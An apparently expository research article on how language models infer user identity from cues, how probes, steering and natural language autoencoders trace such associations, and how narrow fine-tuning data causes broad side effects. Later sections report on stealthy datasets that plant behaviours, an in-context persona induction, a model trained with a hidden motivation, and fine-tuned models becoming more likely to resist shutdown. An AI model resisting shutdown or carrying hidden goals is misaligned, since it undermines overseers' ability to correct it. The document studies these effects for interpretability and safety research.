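The probes and the models' own predictions often disagreed. OLMo's probe never responded to topics associated with women, but those topics made "female" the model's most likely completion in 74% of conversations, up from 16%. With Asian-associated topics, Llama's probe labeled the user "Asian" in 25% of conversations, but the model ranked that group first in fewer than 1%.

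The models almost never named the stereotyped group when asked directly, but the cues had more effect on their answers to indirect questions. After Asian-associated topics, Llama mentioned only that group in 26% of its answers, up from 2%, and one festival story featured Korean street food and K-pop. It is reasonable to guess that a user is Asian if they have brought up Asian food and hobbies six times and then ask about their own culture. These conversations therefore show that the models use the cues, but don't show that using them is a mistake.

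Conversations in which the topics contradict the greeting are a better test of bundling, because the user has already stated their race. Gemma's inferences often matched the topics instead. When users said they were Black and then discussed Hispanic-associated topics, the probe classified them as Hispanic in 74% of conversations and as Black in 24%. The model's own predictions could shift even further. For users who said they were Hispanic and discussed Asian-associated topics, Gemma ranked "Asian" as the most likely race in 91% of conversations and "Hispanic" in 4%. White-associated topics had little effect on the probe's results for users who said they were Black, and it still classified them as Black in 97% of conversations.

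Llama's probe still identified most stated races but was less reliable on gender, classifying 39% of women as men after topics associated with men. In Gemma, gender stereotypes also affected the answers: the model mentioned the stereotyped gender in 8–26% of indirect answers, compared with 0–14% after neutral topics. Race stereotypes mainly made Gemma less likely to repeat the user's stated race. When asked directly, it named a Black user's stated race in 72% of neutral conversations but in 18% after topics associated with Hispanic people.

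### Using the probe to correct the model

Neplenbroek and colleagues then used the probes to steer the models back towards the user's stated group. They multiplied the probe's weights for that group by a constant and added the result to the activations in ten of the later layers. This made the stated group the most likely one in more than 77% of the conflicting conversations and, for many groups, in all of them. The models also mentioned the group more often in their answers. If the constant was too large, the answer broke down into repetitions of the group's name.

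Mentioning a user's correct group more often is not quite the same as stereotyping less. For example, a woman who asks for help with a hobby may want the model to stop assuming she is a man, but not to bring up her gender.

The method failed when users had stated nothing. Steering towards "no information" generally made the models mention the stereotyped group more often in indirect answers. One possible reason is that the "no information" weights distinguish empty greetings from introductions, but adding them to an activation doesn't remove a guess the model has already made about the user.

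### What control tasks can rule out

A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. The standard check is a control task, introduced by Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the researcher gives each distinct word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels instead. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

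selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy may reflect its capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

Random labels are an imperfect test of how much a probe learns by itself. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones, although other evidence suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since activations carry information about which word is present, and the word determines its random label.

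Control tasks also can't detect bundling. A "Russian" probe that has learned to detect vodka instead can still do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, which gives it high selectivity. The activations may therefore encode something correlated with the target property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that they encode the property itself.

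A more useful control for a probe of user identity would attribute the cue to someone else. For example, the user could say that their neighbour loves miso soup and ask what to cook for her. If the "Asian user" probe responds as strongly as it does when the user loves the soup, it is detecting the topic of the conversation rather than the model's belief about the user. Training the probe on explicit greetings doesn't rule this out, because a greeting that contains the word "Asian" also introduces an Asian topic.

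### Whether the internal change tracks the answer

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured how far a cue moves the activations, without training a probe. They used GPT-4o to write 50 sets of matched conversations. Within a set, the conversations had the same structure, but the user's turns contained either cues for one group or neutral details. Each ended with a request for five film recommendations. For activations A at the end of that request, the size of the internal change was

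s = ‖A(with cues) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

The researchers averaged s over the layers that best carried the cue's effect. They found these layers with activation patching, which involved copying one layer's activation from the conversation with cues into the neutral one and checking how far the model's next-word predictions moved towards those it made with the cues.

The study covered nine groups and five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Cues for Black users and for children changed the recommendations significantly in all five models. Cues for White users had no significant effect in any of them. For Black-associated cues, the correlation between s and the increase in films associated with Black culture ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. The highest correlation in the study was 0.87, between s and the change in film plots for Asian-associated cues in Llama. Correlations were generally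 weaker for cues that had little effect on the recommendations.

Larger internal changes correlate with larger changes in the answer, but s measures only the size of a change, not its direction. A conversation about Korean cooking could lead to Korean films in the answer because of its topic alone. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't separate identity from topic. They also chose the layers for their influence on the output, which makes some correlation likely.

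To find out whether cues add up, they combined cues for two attributes, such as race and gender, and fitted

change from both ≈ α × (change from race cues) + β × (change from gender cues)

If the changes added, α and β would both be 1. In Llama, they averaged 0.84 and 0.80. Across all models and pairs of attributes, the formula's error averaged about 35% of the length of the combined change. Using only one of the two cues left about 56% unexplained, so both cues contributed to the combined change.

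The cues' effects added up less fully in the recommendations, where the combined change in film plots was 28–38% smaller than the sum of the changes from each cue alone. One cue occasionally altered the effect of another, but only 12 of 405 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In Llama, for example, replacing White-associated cues with Black-associated ones raised the share of race-associated films by 26 percentage points alongside cues for women, but by only 10 points alongside cues for men. The internal and external measures use different scales, so the experiment doesn't show where the shortfall arises.

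Intervening on the direction provides some causal evidence. In Qwen3-8B, reducing the activations along the race direction lowered the share of race-associated films by 9 to 13 percentage points, while a random direction had almost no effect. However, the intervention was five times as strong as needed to delete the direction, so it reversed the component and made it four times as large.

### Why readable information need not be used

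A probe can detect information that doesn't affect the model's answer, because the rest of the model may use different weights from the probe's. Suppose an activation h contains a component along direction d whenever the text suggests that the user is Russian, and the model's answer depends only on the score w · h. If w is perpendicular to d, a probe can detect the user's presumed nationality perfectly even though this component has no effect on the answer. The model may also cancel the component in a later layer. For example, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that names associated with different races led to equal rates of mortgage approval, even though the internal difference between them grew through most of the layers.

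*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin et al., 2026) compared where in a model stereotype-related information is easiest to read with where it most affects the answer. It used questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab by phone. The text states that the grandson is struggling, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable with the phone. The stereotyped answer is the grandfather.

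At each layer, a probe had to distinguish a question followed by the correct answer from the same question followed by the stereotyped one. To estimate the layer's influence, the researchers used attribution patching, a faster approximation to activation patching:

influence ≈ (gradient of the answer score) · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

The answer score is the difference between the correct option's score and that of the highest-scoring wrong option. The two activations come from versions of the question that should lead to different answers, such as one with the sentence about the grandson and one without it. The gradient is the change in the answer score per unit of activation, as in Yamamoto and colleagues' method for finding culture neurons.

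The probes were most accurate in the middle layers, while influence peaked in the final layer. The distance between the two peaks was 36% of the model's depth in Qwen3-8B, 48% in Gemma 2 9B and 53% in Llama 3.1 8B. Influence can begin before it peaks, however. In Llama, it was already detectable at layer 11, before probe accuracy peaked at layer 15.

Some of the gap is also expected. Everything that affects the answer passes through the final layer, and the approximation is most reliable there because little computation remains. The two methods also compared different pairs of texts. In the probe's pairs, the stereotyped answer was always wrong, so a probe that detected wrong answers would have succeeded without detecting any stereotype. Tumurchuluun and colleagues ran control probes with random labels, which stayed at chance, but this doesn't show whether the original probe detected stereotypes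 or wrong answers.

They found a similar split between meaning and effect in SAE latents. They selected latents that responded differently to stereotyped and alternative answers, such as "grandfather" and "grandson". Of the 139 latents with available descriptions, 123 matched the expected social category, such as age or disability. This match is not very surprising, because a latent that represents old people would respond differently to those two words even if it had nothing to do with stereotypes about technology.

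The descriptions poorly predicted the effects of ablation. Ablating disability latents made Llama more biased on average with one set of SAEs, had almost no average effect with another, and reduced bias in Gemma. Only 6–18% of latents had similar effects across languages, and none had similar effects across social categories.

### Names and presumed cultures

Audits avoid the problem of unused information by testing the answers themselves, though they can't show how the model reached them. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, added a user's first name to questions about food, clothing, rituals and traditions. They used 900 names from 30 countries and four open models, with a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini. Another model judged whether each answer favoured a particular culture, and it agreed with human annotators on 95% of a sample of 300 answers. The effect of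 a name was

share of answers favouring the culture with the name − share favouring it without the name

The second term is needed because the models favoured some cultures, especially those of Japan and India, even when they were given no name.

Korean, Russian and Indian names had strong effects. In Llama, Korean and Russian names raised the share of answers favouring the matching culture by 40 to 50 percentage points. Irish, Brazilian and Philippine names had weak or negative effects, with some models favouring those cultures less often than when given no name. The effect also varied widely between individual names, and a minority of names accounted for much of the bias.

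A model can turn weak evidence, such as a name shared by several countries, into a confident guess. Answers to users called James favoured the United States 12% of the time and Canada 0.6%. For Maria, the figures were 12% for Mexico, 3% for Brazil and 0.8% for Portugal. Pawar and colleagues call this flattening, because the models link a shared name mainly to one country. Population may explain some of the difference, since the United States has far more people called James than Canada does.

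It may be reasonable for a model to adjust its answers somewhat to a user's name, but an audit of single questions can't show whether the model would stop recommending Russian traditions to a user called Dmitri once he says he lives in Almaty. It also can't show whether the name activates a "Russian user" detector or is linked directly to Russian food and clothing.

### Different cues for the same group

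If a model had one detector for each identity, any cue for that identity should affect its answers in much the same way. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts asking for healthcare, salary or legal advice. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The prompts signalled race through a first name, a rewrite in African American English, an earlier conversation with a Black or White user, or an explicit label. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

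For each prompt, the researchers measured how much a cue changed the answer, then checked whether two cues changed the answers to the same prompts in the same way.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists, same race | 0.99 |
| Names and explicit labels, same race | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues, same race | 0.70 |
| African American English and other cues for Black users | 0.49 |
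| Black and White users, same type of cue | 0.98 |
| Same race, different types of cue | 0.66 |

In the last two rows, the type of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. Format may explain part of this, because names and labels both appeared in a line of stored "memory" before the question, and that line could have changed the answers whatever it contained.

Estimates of bias also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers with at least one cue and less favourable answers with another, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Seven sources of cues give 21 pairs to compare, so one such reversal is fairly easy to find. It is more informative that an audit using a single cue would have differed from the majority of cues on the direction of the racial difference 32% of the time,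 and on the direction of the gender difference 23% of the time.

### What this means for a single identity detector

We can write the effect of cue k on the answer to prompt p as

Δₖ(p) = sₖ · g(p) + uₖ(p)

Here sₖ is how strongly the cue activates an identity detector, g(p) is how much the detector affects that answer, and uₖ(p) is the cue's effect through anything else. If cues worked only through the detector, u would be zero. A name and a dialect might then differ in strength, but they would change the answers to the same prompts in the same proportions, and the correlation between their effects would be close to 1. The correlation of 0.49 for dialect therefore suggests that much of its effect doesn't come through the detector.

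A cue can change a model's advice without any measurable guess about the user's identity, just as a probe can detect an identity that has no effect on the advice. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models for the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 identified more than 99% of users explicitly labelled as Black. From dialect alone, Llama identified only 14.5% and GPT-5.2 only 9.7%, and from earlier conversations both identified under 2%. OLMo never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than any other model's.

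Cues can also affect a model's answers through writing style. Earlier conversations made the prompts harder to read and dialect made them easier, and reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations. An identity detector could still contribute. Where the race a model guessed had a significant effect on its advice, it had a larger effect than the race the cue was meant to signal. But the researchers asked for the guess separately, and the same features of the text could have influenced both the guess and the advice.

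For dialect, the researchers compared African American English with standard English, which isn't a specific sign of a White user, and rewriting a question changes more than adding a name does. These differences further weaken the reversals as evidence about race. They also illustrate why a direction found from explicit labels may miss the effects of dialect, because labels and dialect have little in common except the group they are supposed to signal.

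### Cues in real conversations

Users rarely make six stereotyped requests in a row, so in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used about 34,500 conversations between language models and paid participants who had reported their age, gender and other attributes. Probes trained on these conversations did slightly better than guessing in some later layers. Their best F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were about 0.4 when choosing among all the groups and 0.7 when choosing between two equally common groups. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess the attributes directly, it did better than always choosing the most common group for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

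They then added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of each conversation. Where groups received significantly different salary advice, the gap between the most distant groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. But recommendations from two individual conversations could differ by $20,000.

Topic explained more of this variation than identity did. The table shows the average difference between Gemma's salary recommendations for two users.

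| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added nearly $200, while changing the group added $25 or less. But people from different groups tend to choose different topics, so topic is a partial proxy for identity. Younger users, for example, were more likely to discuss looking for a job, and those conversations led to lower salary recommendations. Younger users can therefore get slightly worse advice even if the model doesn't estimate their age, and removing an age detector would not correct this.

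## Tracing a language or historical association back to training data

Finding the training examples behind an association can show why a model learned it. When a model answered in the wrong language, Anthropic traced the fault back to the training data. Other researchers have started with the data, training models on words that mark a historical period and then looking for changes in the models' other behavior.

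### Turning an activation into text

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the fault with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of text instead of a list of active latents.

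An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model:

1. The activation verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation z.
2. The activation reconstructor reads only z and produces a new activation ĥ.

Training reduces the average squared distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error. The usual score is

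fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the NLA does no better than always outputting the average activation. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would focus on in a passage. During reinforcement learning, they also penalized the verbalizer for drifting from that style. A false sentence can still be useful if the reconstructor has learned which activations go with it.

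### "Russian" before "vodka"

In the main example, a user wrote at 3 a.m. that they couldn't sleep and felt like dying. The message began "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka". An early version of Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, which a person in distress might not be able to read.

The association with Russian appeared before the model reached "vodka", the word that might seem to have triggered the switch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the same investigation, gives the explanations for individual words, produced by a tool it calls an activation oracle. At "next", when the model had read only "Mom is sleeping in the next", the explanation already included the claim that the text opened with Russian. At "sitting", which also comes before "vodka", the explanation described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian.

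Similar evidence came from an SAE latent that makes words such as "Russia" and "Moscow" more likely in the output, which was also active at "next". This is a useful check because an SAE only applies fixed weights to an activation, so it is less able than a language model to add information that isn't in the activation.

The researchers then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They also counted how often the explanations mentioned each language in five transcripts, one per language. In all five, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. Vodka could explain only the Russian case, but all five seemed to have something in common.

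All five transcripts came from conversations in which the model switched languages, so they don't show how often the explanations mention a foreign language when the model then answers in English. If that happens often, an early mention of Russian is a weaker sign of a coming switch than these cases suggest.

### The mismatched training pairs

The early references to a foreign language led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found training examples that matched this description.

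Such examples would reward a model for guessing a user's original language from an English translation. A Russian answer is almost always wrong for an ordinary English prompt, but it is the target for a mismatched one. To do well on both, the model has to pick up on anything that distinguishes the mismatched prompts, such as slightly unusual phrasing or topics that Russian speakers raise more often.

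A calculation with invented numbers shows how several weak cues could combine. Suppose 1 in 200 English prompts in the training data has a Russian answer. Each of three cues appears in 20% of those prompts and 0.5% of the others, so each cue multiplies the odds of a Russian answer by 40. If the cues are independent within each group, the probabilities of a Russian answer are as follows.

| Cues observed | Probability of a Russian answer |
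|---|---|
| None yet | 0.5% |
| One | 17% |
| Two | 89% |
| Three | 99.7% |

If vodka is one of three cues, replacing it with champagne lowers the probability of a Russian reply from 99.7% to about 89%, so the model will usually still answer in Russian. The champagne experiment shows that vodka wasn't necessary for the switch to Russian, but not that it had no effect. To measure the effect, researchers would need to sample many replies with vodka and with several neutral drinks in its place, then compare how often the model answers in Russian.

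The mismatched pairs are a convincing explanation because the researchers predicted them before finding them and because one kind of error could account for all five languages. But finding such data is weaker evidence of a cause than removing it and seeing the behaviour change.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) includes this extra step for a different fault, in which models rejected true facts. It traced the fault to examples that taught models to reject false claims. Removing those examples reduced the fault, as did adding examples in which the model accepted true claims. For Opus 4.6, the equivalent would be to remove the mismatched pairs or correct their answers, then retrain from the same starting point.

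### How far to trust the explanations

NLA explanations often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring words. The vodka example fits this pattern. The Russian theme recurred and the SAE latent supported it, but some details were false, since the message did not open with Russian and its English is fluent.

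Anthropic made the verbalizer from an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. If that snapshot had already trained on the mismatched pairs, the verbalizer might also be too quick to guess that a writer is Russian. The SAE latent makes this bias less likely to be the whole explanation.

NLAs helped in a test with a known answer, though most attempts failed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers trained to have a hidden motivation. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor with an NLA identified the motivation in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for an auditor with other tools. This supports using NLAs to suggest hypotheses that researchers then check in other ways.

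The language-switching case also doesn't isolate a single detector. An explanation describes a whole activation, and the method can't show which part produced a particular word. The Russia latent is a candidate, but its activity at "next" doesn't show that the reply depended on it. It could have represented the country while other latents carried the language of the reply.

An intervention could test this. In another experiment, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation, along with related words, and rebuilt activations from both versions. About half the time, adding the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation changed the rhyme in a poem. Changing "Russian" to "English" in the same way would show whether the information in the explanation affects the language of the reply. It wouldn't identify a single detector, because the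 edit can change many latents at once.

Whether this is bundling depends on what the signal represents. If it is meant to detect the language of the text, it is wrong, because the message is in English. If it represents the user's first language, it is a confident guess from very little evidence, similar to the guesses models make from stereotyped food and hobbies. If it represents the language of the reply the model is about to write, it was correct in all five transcripts, and the problem is how the model chose that language.

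### Training on words from another period

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, started from the data instead, fine-tuning models on small sets of examples with a narrow subject, such as outdated bird names or former German city names, and then asking about other subjects. After training on the bird names, a model answered as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, cite one answer that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889.

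A list of birds contains no information about the number of states, so the model must have combined the new examples with something it had already learned about the period. By contrast, the mismatched pairs in the Opus 4.6 data contained English prompts with foreign-language answers, which directly demonstrated the unwanted behaviour. The model only had to extend that behaviour to new prompts.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such datasets. For each of eight behaviours, including answering as if in the nineteenth century, they looked for sets of about 150 prompts and answers that looked like ordinary training data but would produce the behaviour in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. In one of their methods, a language model wrote descriptions of possible datasets, another turned them into examples, and the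 researchers fine-tuned a model on the result. The most successful descriptions went through further rounds of small changes.

To test a dataset, they asked the fine-tuned model 75 to 96 questions, most of which didn't mention the behaviour. For the nineteenth century, one question was what year it is. Another model graded the answers. Of 9,119 candidate datasets, 6,575 raised the target behaviour above its usual rate, according to a stronger grader not used in the search.

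Many of the effects also appeared when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five more Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. In all five models, 85% of the nineteenth-century datasets had a significant effect, compared with 72% of datasets across all eight behaviours and 55% of those for condoning drunk driving.

The search selected these datasets because they worked, so the figures don't show how likely an ordinary collection of old-fashioned words is to change a model in this way. The effects were also often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained the same model on the same data again, as Betley and colleagues had also observed.

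Fine-tuning can have side effects that have little to do with the content of the data. In a sample of 64 datasets, 67% made the model more likely to resist being shut down, although the researchers had designed only an eighth of them to do so. Ye and colleagues think that fine-tuning made the model more likely to answer questions about shutdown instead of giving a standard disclaimer. This explanation is less plausible when a model gives a nineteenth-century date, because it would explain why the model answers a question about the date but not why it gives the wrong century.

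### Whether the association was already there

Marks and colleagues favour the explanation that fine-tuning on old bird names uses a link to the nineteenth century that the model had already learned, rather than creating a new one. They argue that a model learns to simulate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them. On this view, each fine-tuning example is evidence about who is speaking. People who use archaic bird names are more likely to live in the nineteenth century, so training on those names makes the model more likely to simulate a speaker from that period, including the speaker's other beliefs.

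The best evidence that a link already exists in the model comes from experiments without fine-tuning. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B a prompt containing harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, written as questions and answers. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. With enough facts, its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The model's weights never changed, so the facts must have drawn on associations the weights already contained.

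The share of answers as Hitler followed an S-shaped curve as the number of facts rose. This is what we would expect if each fact multiplied the odds of an identity by the same amount r:

odds after n facts = (starting odds) × rⁿ

For example, if the starting odds are one in a million and r = 10, the odds are 1 to 10 after five facts, even after six, and 10 to 1 after seven, so the probability rises from 9% to 91% with the last two facts. But a set of biographical facts can identify one person, whereas a bird name only suggests a period, so the experiment doesn't show that old bird names alone would have the same effect in a prompt.

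Models trained on similar text should learn similar associations, so the spread of effects across models also fits an existing link. Ye and colleagues asked three language models to predict each dataset's effect from its contents. Of the datasets that all three predicted correctly, 84% affected all five of the other models, compared with 53% of those that all three got wrong. Predictable datasets may rely on associations that most models share, though they could also have stronger effects.

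The effect of fine-tuning can depend considerably on the starting model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning on insecure code to versions of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some versions then chose harmful answers more often, and others chose them slightly less often. The direction of the effect changed repeatedly from one saved version to the next. The study suggests, as a conjecture, that the representations fine-tuning builds on may break down and recover during training. The experiment concerned code, but it shows that the fine-tuning data alone didn't determine what the model learned.

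A model can also link historical period and language. *Time Travel Engine* (2026) steered models with directions for historical periods and found that strong enough steering could override the language of a Chinese prompt. The paper interprets this as a combined representation of time and language, but the mixture may come from the texts used to find the directions.

An existing association doesn't explain everything, because a model can know that a bird name is old and still answer in the present. Fine-tuning must have changed how that knowledge affects its answers. A simple formula separates two possible changes in a "nineteenth century" detector:

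activity = a + k × (cue)

Here *a* is the detector's activity when no cue is present, and *k* is how strongly it responds to an old bird name. Fine-tuning could raise either. The models in these experiments behaved as if they were in the nineteenth century even when the question contained no old words, which a higher *k* can't explain. A higher *a* could explain it, but that would be a change in the model's default rather than bundling. The bundling would be in *k*, and could have existed before fine-tuning.

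The Opus 4.6 case looks more like a change in k, because the model switched language only on some prompts. It could probably already recognise English written by Russian speakers to some extent, and the mismatched pairs taught it to answer such English in Russian. The pairs may also have made that recognition too sensitive. Running the vodka prompt through the model before and after it was trained on the pairs could distinguish these changes. If the Russia latent was already active at "next" before training, the pairs mainly changed how the model responded to that activation.

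Fine-tuning can also create a link that the model could not have learned from earlier text. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers took a model that already knew German and trained it on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although the training included no demonstrations of this.

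### From behaviour to data, and from data to behaviour

An advantage of starting from an unwanted behaviour is that the fault and the data are real. But a large training set may contain several plausible causes, and researchers tend to look where they expect to find one. In the hidden-motivation test, AI auditors did better when they could search only the original training text, which contained the relevant documents, than when they could also search the later fine-tuning data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the auditors expected the cause to be in the fine-tuning data and spent most of their effort there.

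The cause is much clearer when researchers choose the training data themselves, because they can compare the same model before and after training. But they find only the effects they test for. Ye and colleagues discovered late in their work that most of their datasets changed more than one behaviour. A researcher who trained a model on old bird names and asked it only about birds would have missed its nineteenth-century answers to other questions.

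Reading the data cannot reliably replace these tests. In one study, 21 machine-learning researchers tried to pick a behaviour that a dataset had produced. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was right in 86%, though often by choosing resistance to shutdown, which was a common side effect. A cause that seems obvious once found, such as the mismatched translations, may have been hard to recognise in advance.

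## What else changes when a concept is steered

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, but like fine-tuning, it can have unintended effects on behaviour. An engineer who steers a model towards Russian wants to change the language of its answers but not their topics, opinions or accuracy.

### Measuring precision

Steering adds a direction d to an activation h at a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αd

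Steering precision is the intended change set against the off-target changes, at matched strength:

precision = (change in the target score) ÷ (average size of the changes in other scores)

Comparing the other effects of steering methods is usually fairer when each method is adjusted to change the target by the same amount. Matching on α would be misleading because directions differ in length and models differ in the size of their activations. For the direction u + 0.7v from the earlier example, the precision for Russian against vodka would be 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, if the output followed the activations exactly.

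A test of a "Russian language" direction could go as follows:

1. Steer at several strengths and keep the range in which the text stays coherent.
2. Score the target, here the share of answers in Russian.
3. Score correlated concepts, such as mentions of Russia or vodka and guesses about the user's nationality, on prompts where they could plausibly come up.
4. Score the quality of the text and the model's accuracy on general questions.
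5. Repeat all this with random directions of the same length, with directions for related concepts such as Ukrainian, and with a prompt that simply asks for Russian.

The related directions in the last step matter because a random direction is a weak comparison. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models towards a task and compared the effect with that of other directions of equal length. In Llama, the task's own direction had an effect of 0.824 and no other direction exceeded 0.085. In Qwen, the task's own direction scored 0.544, but three directions chosen for comparison scored between 0.612 and 0.665. A random direction scored 0.175, so comparing with it alone would have made the effect look specific to the task's direction.

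### Three causes of a side effect

A side effect can come from the direction, the model or the strength.

- The direction may bundle cues, so that adding "Russian" also adds some vodka.
- The concepts may really depend on each other in the model. A model that switches to Russian has to use Cyrillic letters, and a model that adopts one political opinion may adopt others that usually go with it. Even a perfectly pure direction would have these effects.
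- The strength may be too high. A large enough push in any direction can move an activation outside the range that later layers can handle, which damages the whole output.

Suppose steering changes the target by αt. A rough formula for another concept is

off-target change = αb + k(αt) + e(α)

Here b is how much of the other concept the direction contains, k is how much the other concept changes whenever the target does, and e(α) is damage that grows faster than the strength. Dividing by αt gives the side effect per unit of intended change:

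b/t + k + e(α)/(αt)

Turning the strength down shrinks only the last term. To separate the first two, a researcher can rebuild the direction from balanced examples, which lowers b and leaves k unchanged. A researcher can also change the target with a prompt, which bypasses the direction, although the prompt can contain its own cues. If the model has only one direction for both concepts, no balanced dataset will produce a purer one, so rebuilding the direction can't separate b from k.

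### An early test on social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered 29 latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics, at strengths from −20 to 20 on Anthropic's scale. For all 29 latents, accuracy on two knowledge tests changed relatively little between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked a model to complete a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and" (*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*). Without steering, the completions used both "he" and "she". When they steered a latent for awareness of gender bias at strength 5, the model wrote "she" and added a comment about women in nursing. At strength 12, it ignored the request and talked about men in elementary teaching.

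Side effects also appeared inside the usable range. Raising the same latent from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% on a standard test, and its age bias score by 13%. By the measure above, the latent's precision was below 1. The increase in gender bias was surprising because the latent's label suggested it would make the model more careful. Raising a latent for multiple perspectives from 0 to 5 worked better, reducing age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% with little effect on accuracy.

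The political results are the most useful for separating causes. Steering a latent for pro-life views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50% and the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. Steering a latent for immigrants taking jobs raised the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. The pro-life latent didn't seem to respond to text about immigration, but its output direction could still contain something related to immigration.

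Durmus and colleagues also tried prompts that told the model what to think about abortion. The table compares the two methods, treating all changes as percentage points.

| Change | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-life latent, −5 to 5 | +50 | +21.6 | 2.3 |
| Prompt, generally for to generally against abortion rights | +70.2 | +35.2 | 2.0 |
| Prompt, strongly for to strongly against abortion rights | +55.0 | +7.6 | 7.2 |

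The prompts never mentioned immigration, so the model must connect abortion and immigration even without steering. This suggests a real dependence between the two issues, though it may not account for all of the latent's side effect. The high ratio in the last row probably doesn't indicate precision. The prompt strongly in favour of abortion rights led to 41% anti-immigration answers, compared with 16% for the milder version, a difference that is hard to explain.

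These estimates are noisy because they are based on ten sampled answers per question. Anthropic steered the model both while it processed the question and while it answered, so some of the off-target changes may come from distorted processing of the question.

### How common side effects are

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. They built a steering direction for each behaviour from the difference in means between prompts that express it and prompts that suppress it. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the directions reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. For each of these, they found the widest range of strengths that didn't break the text, then collected answers to up to 96 prompts at five strengths. Another model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4.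 They measured the size of each effect as the slope of the line relating score to strength.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the usable range, while steering along random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points. The results were close to linear, so excessive steering strength probably explains little of the side effects within these ranges.

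Many of the side effects were versions of the same change, mostly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. This pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance. For example, steering towards in-depth explanation also increases initiative and reduces concision. Some of this probably shouldn't be called bundling, since an in-depth explanation can hardly be short. But about half of the significant side effects barely changed when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern.

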